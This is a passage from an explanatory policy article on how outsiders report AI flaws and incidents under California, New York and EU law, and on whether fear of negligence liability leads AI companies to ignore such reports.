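Outsiders can also report to the authorities directly. California and New York must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. The state offices that receive these reports must review those from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. In the EU, people can file a complaint if they believe a provider has infringed the AI Act. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office may act on such a complaint and order the provider to give it access to the system and explain how it works. It could then investigate causes that a black-box tester can only guess at.

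The July 2026 amendment gives outsiders' reports more direct weight. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the ban can cover a system built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, including measures "to correct observed or reported misuse". A provider that ignores a reproducible report of such output may therefore be offering an illegal product, even if it was never required to file an incident report.

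### Does fear of liability discourage providers from recording reports?

A legal duty that applies only once a company knows about a problem gives the company some reason to avoid finding out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that negligence law has a similar effect. An injured person generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. Both are easier to prove with a dated report of the flaw that caused the harm and the company's acknowledgment of that report. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", so a company may prefer to leave a report unanswered.

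The evidence for this is indirect. The scholars described an incentive but did not document companies ignoring reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that this changed how it handled reports. The automated reply that Barton-Cooper received from xAI is consistent with the theory, but an understaffed safety team would explain it equally well.

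There are also reasons to doubt that ignoring a report protects a company. A plaintiff's lawyers may find the unanswered email on its server, and a jury may judge an ignored warning more harshly than a flaw the company tried to repair. In US federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have plenty to lose in court, invite reports and pay for some of them. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, vendors mostly justified their exclusions by citing a lack of security impact or the nature of language models, though a company worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to mention that worry in its policy.

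Fear of liability may well influence how some companies respond to reports, but nobody has shown how many. Researchers could test this by reporting comparable flaws to many vendors and describing an injury in only some of the reports. If fear of liability matters, vendors should be slower to acknowledge the reports that describe an injury, because those would help a plaintiff most.

Legislators have tried to make reporting less risky for companies. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) explains that New York's governor let companies qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled. The final law lets large developers argue that someone else caused the harm, and it creates no new right for private individuals to sue. Both states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests. But New York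 can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one. These provisions don't cover ordinary reports of wrong answers. A law could stop plaintiffs from using a company's acknowledgment of such a report against the company, but it should leave the report itself available as evidence, because an injured user may have no other way to prove that the company knew about the error.
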